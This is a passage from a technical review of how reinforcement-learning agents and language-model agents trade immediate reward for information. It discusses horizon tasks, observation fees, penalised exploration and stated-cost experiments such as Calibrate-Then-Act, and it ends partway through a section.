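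The final success rate counts a success on the third attempt as much as one on the first. Training with a discount of 1 would maximize that rate, so an ideal learner should do better as the discount approaches 1. But a discount of 0.9 did worse than 0.6 in two of the three tasks, which suggests a difficulty in training, such as noisier feedback when an action gets credit for events two attempts later.

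Jiang and colleagues write in a caption that a higher discount factor encourages more exploration, but their ablation measured success, and they report no measurement of exploration at different discount factors. They do measure the variety of action sequences that an agent produces on the same task. LaMer's agents were more varied than those trained on single attempts and less varied than the untrained model. The untrained model solved only 4.5% of MineSweeper boards on its first attempt, so variety alone is as much a sign of noise as of useful exploration.

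Plotting first-attempt success against the discount would be a better use of the same agents. If agents give up early success to gain information, those trained with a discount of 0.3 should have little or no first-attempt loss in MineSweeper, and the loss should grow as the discount passes the break-even value. Because LaMer trains agents on first attempts equally often at every discount, this comparison would also remove the difference in first-attempt practice.

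### Removing the credit between attempts

LaMer did not test a discount of zero, but *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it. One version kept the three attempts and the written reflections but credited each attempt only with its own reward. Agents trained this way still improved from one attempt to the next, but they ended with lower success rates than agents trained with the full method. The full method rewards each attempt's improvement over the previous one, and without discounting these improvements add up to the reward of the last attempt alone.

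With the full method, success in Sokoban rose from 40.6% to 77.3% over successive attempts. Yang and colleagues attribute this rise to strategic probing, but their measure counts a task as solved once any attempt has succeeded, so it can never fall. If every puzzle were equally hard, an agent with a 40.6% chance on each independent try would reach 79% after three tries. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, which makes the rise harder to get from repeated tries alone, but these figures alone are not evidence that the agent accepted a loss to gain information.

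Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, using either single attempts or series of three, and tested it on two unfamiliar games. In a maze that showed only the agent's immediate surroundings, they counted how many new squares the agent visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The untrained model visited 1.64, the model trained on single attempts 4.11, and the model trained on series 4.69. Training on single attempts, which gave no credit for later attempts, therefore produced about four-fifths of the increase, much as exploration persisted in the bandit when later reward had zero weight.

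The number of new squares visited doesn't measure how much an agent gives up to explore, and a more capable agent may just cover more ground. The counts also come from different mazes, because each model failed on a different set. Still, the result is a reason not to credit all of an agent's exploration to training on later reward.

The weight on later attempts mattered more in the other game, Mastermind, where the agent has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. It had only three guesses per attempt, which left little room to use the feedback before the attempt ended. On the third attempt, the model trained on series solved 59% of the puzzles, compared with 21% for the model trained on single attempts and 27% for the untrained model. In the maze, which allowed up to nine moves per attempt, the gap between the two trained models was much smaller, with 55% for the one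 trained on series and 45% for the one trained on single attempts. Lin and colleagues tested only two games, but the results fit the idea that credit for later attempts matters most when a single attempt is too short for the agent to use what it learns.

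## One agent told how many choices remain

Comparing networks that were trained differently does not show whether each one follows a fixed routine. A stricter test is to tell a single network how many choices remain and check whether it accepts a larger loss when more remain.

### Why the agent needs a clock

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows what goes wrong when an agent can't tell how much time remains. In its simplest example, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump once, which earns 1 point but then loses 1 point on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that sees only its position cannot follow that plan, because the last step looks like all the others.

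In another example, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from an exit it must reach before time runs out. Waiting is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash. With unlimited time, waiting always succeeds, while overtaking at every step succeeds only 35% of the time. With nine steps left, waiting succeeds about 0.2% of the time and overtaking 13%. A network given the remaining time as an input learned to choose between the two moves based on the car's position and the time left. Networks without that input learned fixed mixtures of the two moves that differed between training runs.

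One set of weights can therefore produce behavior that varies by degree with time. But the driver has no information to gain, so its response to time concerns risk.

Pardo and colleagues add that a count of the steps already taken is enough if the time limit never varies. Lange and Sprekeler's networks had such a count. When the horizon differs between tasks, an agent at the same count can have either one choice left or six. If half the games are of each kind, even an optimal agent without a cue has to make the same choice in both, so it gives later rewards half the weight it would if it knew the game was long.

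### The horizon task with a trained network

The horizon task, which psychologists designed for people, mixes short and long games. Each game starts with four forced pulls that give either equal information (two results from each arm) or unequal information (one result from one arm and three from the other). The player then makes one free choice in a short game or six in a long game, and researchers measure the first free choice.

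An optimal agent with six free choices left should give up about 4 points to pull the less-known arm, if individual rewards have a standard deviation of 8 points. This estimate assumes that the agent starts with no expectations about the arms, makes one test pull and then stays with whichever arm looks better.

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the task to meta-trained networks in their 2022 paper, *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*. Each network was recurrent, with 128 units, and received its previous action and reward along with a cue for whether the game was short or long. One arm averaged 40 or 60 points, and the other's average was 4 to 30 points higher or lower. During the forced pulls, the network received the dictated actions and their rewards but was not trained on them. Training covered 32 million games.

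Each network also had a limit on its description length, the number of bits needed to store its weights. The limits ran from 100 to 10,000 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Even the loosest limit allows less than a third of a bit for each of the network's roughly 49,000 recurrent connections.

The table gives the results for the first free choice. *F* compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained, and η² is the share of all variation that the factor explains.

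| Choice | Effect of a longer horizon | Change in that effect as description length rises |
|---|---|---|
| The less-known arm, under unequal information | More frequent: *F*(1,194) = 56.50, η² = 0.20 | Grows: *F* = 17.48, η² = 0.06 |
| The arm that looks worse, under equal information | More frequent: *F* = 6.80, η² = 0.03 | No detectable change: *F* = 0.02 |

The networks picked the less-known arm more often when they had six choices left, and noise alone would not produce this larger effect. That arm is the better one in half the games, so an agent whose choices became more random would still pick it about half the time.

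Each network faced both horizons with the same weights, so the shift must come from its use of the cue. Comparing separately trained networks could not show this. Thompson sampling would not produce the shift, because it ignores the horizon. But in another experiment, where every game had ten choices, Binz and Schulz found that the networks with the loosest limits resembled Thompson sampling more than any other rule they considered. A network that closely matches Thompson sampling at one horizon may therefore still change its behavior when the horizon changes.

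The smaller effect is less clearly purposeful. Under equal information, the agent would learn no more from one arm than the other, so an optimal agent gains little or nothing by choosing the one that looks worse. The networks still chose the worse-looking arm somewhat more often in long games, possibly because a total over six rewards is a noisier training signal than a single reward, so training corrects small mistakes less reliably.

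Binz and Schulz varied the description length to imitate growing up. In an earlier study of 147 people aged 12 to 28, the horizon's effect on choosing the less-known arm grew during adolescence, while its effect on random choices stayed constant. The networks reproduced both patterns as their storage limit rose, but the growth was about half as strong as in people. Raising the reward noise by 50% during training made the growth stronger, though still weaker than in people.

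The growth suggests that responding to the horizon takes storage, because a network has to track how much information it has about each arm and combine that with the cue. Under a tight limit, training keeps whatever earns the most reward per bit, and this response earns little. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* even found that the strength of directed exploration, meaning a preference for the more informative arm, did not affect reward in simulations of the horizon task. By the one-test-pull estimate, choosing the less-known arm gains about 7 points at most, in a game worth more than 300. A difference that small would not show up in a few hundred games, but it can affect training over 32 million.

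Binz and Schulz report how often the networks chose the less-known arm, but not how much worse that arm could look before the networks stopped choosing it. Their result therefore shows the direction of the response but not the exploration cost in points.

### Two horizons give a contrast, not a curve

A network that behaves differently with one choice left than with six may still give up no more immediate reward to explore with six left than with three. It could have learned to add the same bonus to the less-known arm in every long game. The cue has only two values, one choice or six, so nobody could test how these networks behave with three. The storage limit doesn't rule out a fixed bonus either, because two memorized responses take up almost no space.

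A human experiment by Wang, Gerken and colleagues, in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, shows how to get a curve. People played games with two machines, each of which paid the same amount on every pull. The program first guided them to one machine, which revealed its payout, and then gave them 1, 2, 5 or 10 free choices. A single pull reveals everything about the other machine, so the optimal price is easy to calculate. On a scale where every payout from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the known payout λ at which trying the other machine just breaks even with *r* choices left satisfies

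$$\frac12+(r-1)\,\frac{1+\lambda^2}{2}=r\lambda\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r}$$

The left side is the expected payout of the first try plus the better of the two machines on every later choice. The right side is the reward from staying with the known machine. One version of the experiment used whole-number payouts from 1 to 100, which gives these values:

| Choices left | Break-even payout of the known machine | Most points worth giving up |
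|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.1 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 69.6 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 76.5 | 26.0 |

An agent willing to give up as many as 19 points to explore whenever it had more than one choice left would look optimal if it were tested only with one choice left and with five. Its limit would be about 10 points too high with two choices left and about 7 points too low with ten.

In another version, with payouts from 1 to 5, an optimal player tries the unknown machine in 60% of games with two or five choices left and in 80% with ten. People tried it in 70.2% of games with two choices left, 71.7% with five and 74.2% with ten, a much smaller increase than the optimal player's. Rats in the same study also sought information, but unlike people, they tried an unknown feeder less often with six choices left than with one.

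The later choices of a long game are not a clean substitute for the missing horizons. The number of choices remaining does fall from six to one, but players have seen different rewards by then. In data from 1,392 people, *Random Exploration is Random* found that choices generally became more predictable over a long game, but the last choice was still less predictable than the only free choice of a short game. One choice remains in both cases, so the remaining horizon cannot explain that difference.

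### Centaur and the limits of imitation

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including the horizon task. The later journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, reports that fine-tuning improved the fit to people's choices in every experiment. The average improvement is equivalent to raising the probability the model gives to a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%. When the fine-tuned model played the horizon task itself, it earned about as much as people did and showed a similar level of directed exploration.

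Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a less favorable conclusion using the games of 31 people from the original study of the task. When the prompt contained a person's earlier choices, Centaur predicted the next one about as well as a model built for such tasks. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices, they lacked the difference between short and long games seen in people's choices.

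Both findings could be correct, because an agent that adds the same information bonus at both horizons can match the average human bonus and still show no horizon effect. Namazova and colleagues also used a different measure. They counted how often Centaur chose the arm with the higher true average and did not estimate an information bonus.

The gap between prediction and play probably comes from the record of earlier games. On the first free choice, the current game looks the same whether a person or Centaur is playing, because the experimenter dictated everything so far, but the prompt also includes the previous games. If a person has been trying less-known arms in long games, a model can continue that pattern without inferring why it makes sense, whereas Centaur has no human pattern to continue when it plays alone.

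Even a perfect horizon effect in Centaur would be weak evidence that it seeks information as a means to reward. Fine-tuning adjusted the model to match people's choices, regardless of how many points those choices earned. People accept larger losses when more choices remain, so a model that copies them well would too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a similar problem with another task, in which some people plan ahead and others repeat what has recently paid off. Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies, but it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

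Tasks in which people depart from the optimum are more informative, because a model that imitates people should behave differently in them from one that maximizes reward. With payouts from 1 to 5, the imitating model should try the unknown machine in about 72% of games with five choices left and 74% with ten, while the reward-maximizing model should try it in 60% and 80%, respectively.

### Language models that know the horizon

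No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a current language model at several horizons and measure the largest loss it accepts at each one. The closest experiments each lack part of that design.

*EconEvals* (2025) tested whether models explore too little because they do not know how long a task will last. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an exploration rate of 0.23 when the prompt stated that there were 100 periods, and 0.28 when the prompt added that only the best action would count. Not knowing the horizon therefore cannot fully explain its low exploration. However, the prompts stated only one horizon, so the results do not show whether the model would explore less with 10 periods, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model.

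*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tracked exploration in a four-armed bandit task whose payouts changed over time. Models tended to explore more than people at the beginning and less toward the end. This decline could come from keeping track of the remaining choices or from a habit of exploring early. Turning on the models' reasoning increased directed exploration in a shorter two-armed task, but even reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration in the four-armed task.

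JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, varied the horizon and told the models what it was. In one task, models search a tree with hidden rewards, where some branches start well and then level off, while others start badly but lead to the best rewards. GPT-5 found 58% of the maximum reward with 36 queries, 63% with 48 and 77% with 60. A simple program that mixes exploring and exploiting found 94%, 96% and 97%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting cannot help an optimal searcher, so the models were making poor use of a long run.

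These scores depend only on the best reward found, so they do not measure exploration cost. A query with a poor result uses up part of the budget but loses no reward. A larger budget also tends to improve the best reward found even by an agent that searches at random. The budgets differ by less than a factor of two, so even an optimal change in exploration would be hard to see.

### How language models represent time spans

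A model could explore badly at long horizons because it has no usable internal measure of time. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, looked for such a measure in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell short time spans from long ones in sentences about topics like personal finance and careers. Then they took sentences that differed only in when an event would happen, such as a family waiting for a child to be born "tomorrow", "next year" or "in five hundred years", and measured where ten time spans fell along the direction the probe had found.

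The position rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time span, and the fit explained more than 90% of the variation on average in every model. Going from 1 day to 10 days moves the activity about as far as going from 1 year to 10 years. A compressed scale like this could suit decisions about exploration, because the amount of reward an agent should give up for information also rises more and more slowly as the horizon grows. But the models read sentences about calendar time, not the number of choices left, and they had nothing to explore.

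Gupta and Shenk also found that representing a time span is different from using it. They ranked each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, first by how well a probe could read the time span from the head, and then by how much the model's output depended on the head when the time span changed. For sentences that stated the time span outright, six of the seven models had no head in the top ten of both rankings.

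Shifting activity along the time direction changed the next-word predictions of six models but had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because of an error in that run. The representation therefore somewhat influences what most of these models write, but next-word predictions about savings or careers do not measure what a model would give up for information. To test this, researchers could give a model a bandit task, shift its internal representation of how many choices remain without changing the prompt, and check whether the largest loss it accepts for information also changes.

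## Experiments that change the price of information

An agent that seeks information as a means to reward should gather less of it when the price rises, even if the horizon and the arm spread stay the same. The most direct test is to deduct reward each time the agent observes its surroundings. Another is to make the agent accept a loss before it can find anything better.

### Paying to look

Ordinary reinforcement learning shows the agent the result of every action for free. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, charged for it, because observations can be expensive in medicine and materials science. At each step, their agent chose an action and also whether to measure the result. Training maximized reward minus fees:

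$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(r_t-c\,m_t\right)\right]$$

Here *c* is the fee, and *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the agent measures and 0 otherwise. An agent that skipped a measurement had to estimate its position from its record of each action's past effects.

At a fee of 0.01, trained agents measured on 10.50 of 18.52 steps per episode in a larger version of Frozen Lake. In Taxi, a game of picking up and delivering passengers, they measured on 12.13 of 15.30 steps. Measuring became less frequent during training as the agents' own estimates improved, as expected, since a measurement is worth less to an agent that can predict its result. But a fully trained agent would have needed no measurements, because actions in these versions of the games always had the same effect and the agents knew their starting position. The agents also began training with a built-in preference for measuring,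 and in a simpler task a stronger initial preference led to more measurements, so the amount they measured reflects the training setup as well as the fee.

In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) varied how many points an agent lost for each measurement. In Cartpole, an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. When measuring deducted no points, the trained network measured at every step. When each measurement deducted 0.3 points, it measured at every second step and still kept the pole up for all 200 steps.

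Networks trained at fees of 0.1 and 0.2 learned the same alternating pattern, although the contrast looks like a graded response to the fee. The table compares their scores with what two fixed patterns would earn.

| Fee per measurement | Measuring every step | Measuring every second step | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 190 | 190.03 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 180 | 180.07 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 170 | 170.10 |

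These scores imply about 99.7 measurements per episode at all three fees. The network had no internal memory. When it skipped a measurement, it received the previous one again, flagged as out of date but with no indication of its age. In practice, this limited the network to skipping one step at a time.

An optimal agent with the same limitation would also respond in a single jump. At any positive fee, it should drop the half of the measurements it can do without. The other half are worth taking until the fee approaches 2 points, when 100 measurements would use up the entire 200-point reward. The results therefore don't show that the network follows a fixed routine, despite the flat response between 0.1 and 0.3, or that it adjusts finely to the fee, despite the change between 0 and 0.1.

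A recurrent network needed only a few measurements per episode at a fee of 0.3. Its lead over the memoryless network grew with the fee, but this would happen even if it measured equally often at every fee. With 20 measurements per episode, for example, it would lead by 8 points at a fee of 0.1 and by 24 at 0.3. Bellinger and colleagues show its measurements only at 0.3, so its growing lead is not evidence that it measured less as the fee rose.

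### When the agents chose to look

The timing of measurements within an episode is more informative because the weights and the fee stay the same. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the 2021 network measured at every step early in the flight, at every second step in the middle, and not at all near the landing. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm above a line, the network measured at every second step for about two-thirds of the episode, then more often as the arm approached the line and the choice of action became more delicate.

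Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, set the price differently, by paying a bonus for steps without a measurement. A step in Cartpole earned 1 point with a measurement and 1.1 without. They compared the memoryless design from 2021 with a new agent that chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before looking again. At the same prices, the two designs bought very different amounts of information:

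| Task | Steps measured, 2021 design | Steps measured, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 73% | 44% |
| Acrobot | 49% | 69% |
| Lunar Lander | 75% | 39% |

In the video game Pong, both agents looked less often while the ball was moving away from their paddle and more often when it was close to either paddle, which is sensible when each look has a price. But the 2021 agent also tended to stop looking once it was on course to succeed, and it generally lost the point when something unexpected happened. In Acrobot, it measured less near the end, the opposite of the earlier result. A network's choice of when to look can therefore depend on how the experimenter sets the price, or on chance events in training.

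In all of these experiments, the researchers retrained the agents for each price. They never tested one frozen network across a range of prices with the current price as an input, so the results concern what training produces at a given price. In a bandit, an agent explores to learn how a new task works, but here the information helped the agent control a pole or a spacecraft over the next few steps.

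More recent work uses more realistic measurement costs. *To Measure or Not* (2025) applies the idea to crop management and argues that different measurements should have different costs, as they do on a farm. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study measurements that do harm later, such as a health app's surveys of its users. They prove that measuring can still increase the total reward of the best policy. Delayed harm would be a useful test because only an agent that takes later reward into account has a reason to limit such measurements.

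### Accepting a loss first

In a new task, the loss from exploring can come long before any benefit. During training, this can lead networks to stop exploring before they have learned to use what they find, as Norman and Clune saw in their bandit. Raising the sure arm's payout from 0 to 0.5 points cut the average total of networks trained with RL² from 117.9 points to 56.1. An agent that can ignore the sure arm loses nothing when its payout rises, and Thompson sampling scored about 123 in both versions.

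In Norman and Clune's second test, Dark Treasure Rooms, an agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid with eight hidden objects. It has nine moves per episode and spends ten episodes in the same room. Each object's value is drawn uniformly from a range between a negative number and 2, and the agent receives that value in every episode in which it reaches the object. Norman and Clune lowered the bottom of the range in steps, so that exploring carried larger penalties.

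If the lowest possible value is −4, an unknown object loses the agent 1 point on average. But one object in three is positive, with an average value of 1. An agent that returns only to the positive ones gains an average of 1/3 of a point per later episode for each object it has found. It needs more than three later episodes to gain more than it first lost, and it has up to nine. The table shows this calculation for three versions of the task, along with the average total reward of four training methods. VariBAD trains part of the network to infer which task it is in, HyperX adds a temporary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and First-Explore is Norman and Clune's method.

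| Lowest object value | Average loss on first contact | Possible gain over nine later episodes | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.83 | 0.41 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| −3.46 | 0.73 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| −4 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Even when the penalty for exploring was highest, exploring could gain three times what it lost, but the networks trained with RL² and VariBAD hardly moved. VariBAD's falling scores therefore don't look like a sensible response to the rising penalty. When no object had a negative value, RL² and VariBAD earned 7.2 and 9.6 points in only six episodes.

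In the −4 version, RL² and VariBAD learned to stand still almost immediately. HyperX moved around while its bonus lasted, then mostly stood still as the bonus faded to zero. Training HyperX for ten times as long produced the same result.

### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

First-Explore trains its explore and exploit policies separately. The explore policy gets credit when the exploit policy's next episode beats the best one so far. Reward it loses while exploring does not count against it, so those losses cannot train it to stop exploring. In the bandit, First-Explore earned about 128 points whether the sure arm's reward was 0 or 0.5.

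This makes First-Explore useful for checking whether exploration is worthwhile, but poorly suited to a dose-response test, because the explore policy never learns the price of information. Norman and Clune warn that such a policy could be unsafe where mistakes do real damage. The price affects only the search, run after training, that sets the number of exploratory episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a similar option for language-model agents, in which exploratory episodes earn zero reward during training, which would also hide the price from the policy.

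A third task, Ray Maze, shows how a fixed schedule can lower an agent's score. The agent has four episodes in a maze with three goals and can reach only one goal per episode. Each goal has a 30% chance of adding 1 point and otherwise subtracts 1 point. Trying an unknown goal loses 0.4 points on average, but the chance to return to a good one adds an average of 0.3 points for each remaining episode. The average net gain is therefore 0.5 points with three episodes left after the attempt, 0.2 with two, and −0.1 with one.

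An optimal agent tries one goal in the first episode, and tries another in the second only if the first goal was bad. This earns 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64 points on average, if the agent can always reach a goal in time. A schedule that explores for exactly one episode can earn at most 0.5. First-Explore earned 0.47, while networks trained with RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place and earned nothing.

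### Missing information that is free

Training can also fail to discover exploration that sacrifices no reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied tasks in which the first episode is reserved for exploration and its rewards do not count toward the goal. They describe a chicken-and-egg problem. A network can't estimate how useful exploring is until it can use the results, which it can't learn to do without exploring.

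In their simplest example, each episode is a single choice. During exploration, one action reveals which problem the agent is facing, and the others reveal nothing. Afterward, one action earns 1 point and the rest earn 0, with a different winning action in each problem. RL² estimates the revealing action's value from the reward the agent currently earns after taking it. At first the agent earns little even when it knows which problem it faces, so the revealing action looks no better than the others. If there are eight actions and the agent chooses randomly 10% of the time, it would take the revealing action only about once in 80 episodes. It needs many such episodes to learn which action wins in each problem.

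DREAM avoids the circular dependence between learning to explore and learning to exploit by giving the exploitation policy a code that identifies each training problem. That policy can then learn before the agent explores well. The exploration policy learns to find the information in the code that matters for reward, so the agent doesn't need the code in new problems.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a general version of this example, RL² needs more training samples than DREAM by a factor that grows at least in proportion to

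$$|A|^{H}\,|M|$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, *H* is the number of steps in an episode and |*M*| is the number of problems. With eight actions, each additional step multiplies this factor by eight. The proof is about speed. RL² can eventually learn the best strategy in this example, but a training run of realistic length might end long before it does.

Networks showed the same problem in larger tasks. In one grid world, a map showed where several buses went. An agent trained with DREAM learned to read the map during the exploration episode and then took the right bus. Agents trained with two methods that learn exploration and exploitation together ignored the map and walked, earning no more than an agent that never explored. In a 3D task, a sign gave the color of the object to collect. Agents trained with the joint methods did not learn to read the sign, and they avoided every object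 so as not to pick the wrong one.

The RL² networks in Norman and Clune's bandit had no such difficulty when exploring carried no penalty. In the bandit, the reward from a pull shows how good the arm is, whereas a map or a sign is useless until the network learns what it means. Removing the penalty therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn to explore.

### Telling a bad deal from a failure to learn

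If exploration falls as its price rises, the information may no longer be worth the price, or the price may have kept the agent from learning to use the information during training. Norman and Clune's bandit shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. Its uncertain arms have a spread of 1, and the break-even calculation for a 100-pull Gaussian bandit implies that an optimal agent would explore whenever the sure arm's reward was below 1.2 points. At 2 points it would not explore, since even perfect knowledge of an arm would be worth less than the reward given up to try it. Yet four of the five RL² networks had already stopped exploring at 0.5. An experimenter who raised the sure arm's reward from 0 to 2 would see exploration disappear, as theory predicts, but well before the information stopped being worth its price.

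Language-model agents penalized for each search can run into similar trouble. In *SAAS* (2026), a fixed penalty reduced searches and accuracy until training collapsed. In *TAR* (2026), no setting that used only a penalty matched the accuracy of training without one.

The most basic check is to compare the network with the optimal policy at each price. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) provides a benchmark for agents that pay for each experiment and can stop at any time. Cheng and Huan prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, the agent should stop exactly when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing. The value of continuing depends on how well the agent chooses later experiments, so a half-trained agent may be right to stop early given its limited skill. The comparison must therefore be with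 the best possible agent, and it is informative only at prices where that agent would explore. At higher prices, a network that never learned to explore will look optimal.

Researchers could test the training explanation directly by training networks with the sure arm's payout at 0, then raising it in small steps as training continues. If these networks still explored at 0.5, where most networks trained from scratch did not, the earlier failure would be due to training. If they stopped exploring somewhat above 1.2, that would match the value of the information. Lowering the payout again would be a further check, since networks that had lost the ability to explore might not resume.

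Cheng and Huan used a related remedy. Their agents tended to get stuck stopping too early, so they first forced the agents to continue and then gradually let them choose when to stop. This helped most when later experiments depended strongly on earlier ones. The agents earned reward for information itself, minus costs, so the result concerns learning to explore, not whether an agent values information as a means to other rewards. In HyperX, a bonus made exploring attractive early on, but the networks had not learned to use their discoveries by the time the bonus faded. Starting with a low price may therefore not be enough, and researchers should confirm that a network can use information before they raise the price.

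Experimenters can test whether a network lacks the skill to use information by giving it the information without any loss of reward. In a bandit task, they could dictate one or more pulls of every arm, as psychologists do in the Horizon Task, and then let the network choose. If it picks a good arm, a lack of skill does not explain why it won't give up reward for the same information. A poor choice is harder to interpret, because a network trained only where exploring loses more reward than it gains would never have needed the skill.

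Training one network on a mixture of prices, with the current price as an input, would avoid much of this ambiguity. The network would practice using information at low prices and face high prices with the same weights. Results should be shown separately for each network, since identically trained networks can split into explorers and non-explorers near the threshold. If a single network explored at low prices and stopped close to the break-even price, that would be much better evidence that it weighs cost against benefit than the same pattern across networks trained separately at each price.

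## Language-model agents facing stated costs and budgets

A language model's instructions can state the cost of information, so researchers can test the same weights at many different costs. The experiments on observation fees and penalized exploration did not do this. But language models also have habits from earlier training, such as checking everything before acting, which may persist whatever cost the instructions state.

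In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) looked for both outcomes in three tasks, using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025. In each task, every step that gathers information multiplies the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A lower factor reduces the reward more: at 0.2, one step leaves the agent with 20% of it.

### Three boxes and one prize

In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize of 1. At each step the agent can either commit to a box and end the game, or check a box, which reveals whether the prize is inside and multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ.

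If the likeliest box's probability exceeds γ, the agent should commit to it at once, because a plan that starts with a check can never earn more than γ. In one published case, the boxes have a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of holding the prize, and γ is 0.2. Committing to the 68% box earns 0.68 on average. If the agent checks that box first, it finds the prize 68% of the time. Otherwise it commits to the 28% box, which now has an 87.5% chance. The average reward is

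$$0.2\times(0.68+0.32\times0.875)=0.192$$

so the agent should commit without checking.

With three boxes, committing can also be right when the probability is slightly below γ. In this example, at γ = 0.7, committing earns 0.68 and checking first earns 0.672. The two earn the same when γ is about 0.708, so an optimal agent commits at γ = 0.7 and checks first at γ = 0.8.

Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with different odds and discount factors. They tested the model with and without written reasoning, and with and without the odds in the prompt. The optimal policy earned 0.649.

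| Odds in the prompt | Written reasoning | Matched the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The jump from 23% to 94% makes the model's initial failure look worse than it was. An agent matches the optimal policy only if it starts with the most likely box. Without the odds, it can do that only by luck, in about a third of games. In the case above, the reasoning model without the odds assumed all three boxes were equally likely and correctly calculated that guessing would earn 0.333 and checking first 0.133. It weighed the price of checking properly but lacked the information to pick the right box.

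The two versions that saw the odds give a fairer comparison. Without written reasoning, the model seemed to follow a fixed routine in the same case. It checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the last one. After two checks, even a correct guess was worth only 0.04.

With reasoning, the model responded almost optimally to changes in both the odds and the price, despite having no training on this task. However, the prompt explained the discount and told the model to balance gathering information against acting in time. The result therefore shows that the model can calculate the trade-off when the prompt sets it up, but not that it would look for the trade-off by itself.

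### Paying to look up an answer

In a question-answering task, the agent could answer from memory or first retrieve a document, which multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. Retrieval is worthwhile if γ times the chance of a correct answer with the document is at least the chance without it. Always retrieving gave 57.8% correct answers, and never retrieving gave 22.6%. If the chance of a correct answer with a document is 57.8%, the agent should retrieve only when its chance of answering correctly from memory is below about 6% at γ = 0.1, or below about 38% at γ = 0.65.

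| Agent | Questions with retrieval | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and a confidence estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

These averages don't show how retrieval changed with price. Without reasoning, the model retrieved almost every time at every price. With reasoning, it retrieved less often but adjusted only weakly to the price. Ding and colleagues found that it tended to answer if it could recall a plausible candidate and to retrieve otherwise. The model with the confidence estimate retrieved slightly more often overall, with much more retrieval at low prices and less at high prices.

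The estimate came from the model's own stated confidence, which was off by an average of 62 percentage points. Since the model answered only 23% of questions correctly from memory, most of that error must have been overconfidence. Ding and colleagues used other questions to fit a correction that reduced the error to 3 points, then put the corrected estimate in the prompt.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the weak response to price. An agent that trusted the original confidence and weighed it correctly against the price would rarely have retrieved anything, but the model retrieved for 61% of questions. The model seems not to have turned its uncertainty into a number it could compare with the price.

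### A first move that training did not change

In the third task, the agent has to write code that answers a question about a data file, but it doesn't know which of three delimiters separates the columns, which of two quotation marks the file uses, or whether to skip the first row. That makes 12 possible formats. A test reveals one of these details, and running the code shows whether the agent's guess worked. The filename also gives hints, such as "_eu", which makes semicolons more likely.

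In the tasks Ding and colleagues used, each test and each code run reduces the final reward. They set the penalty for a code run at 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times the penalty for a test and stated the discount factors in the prompt. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 1,400 tasks, each repeated at all four ratios. Another version also received estimated odds for each formatting detail, from a small separate model that had learned to estimate them from the filenames.

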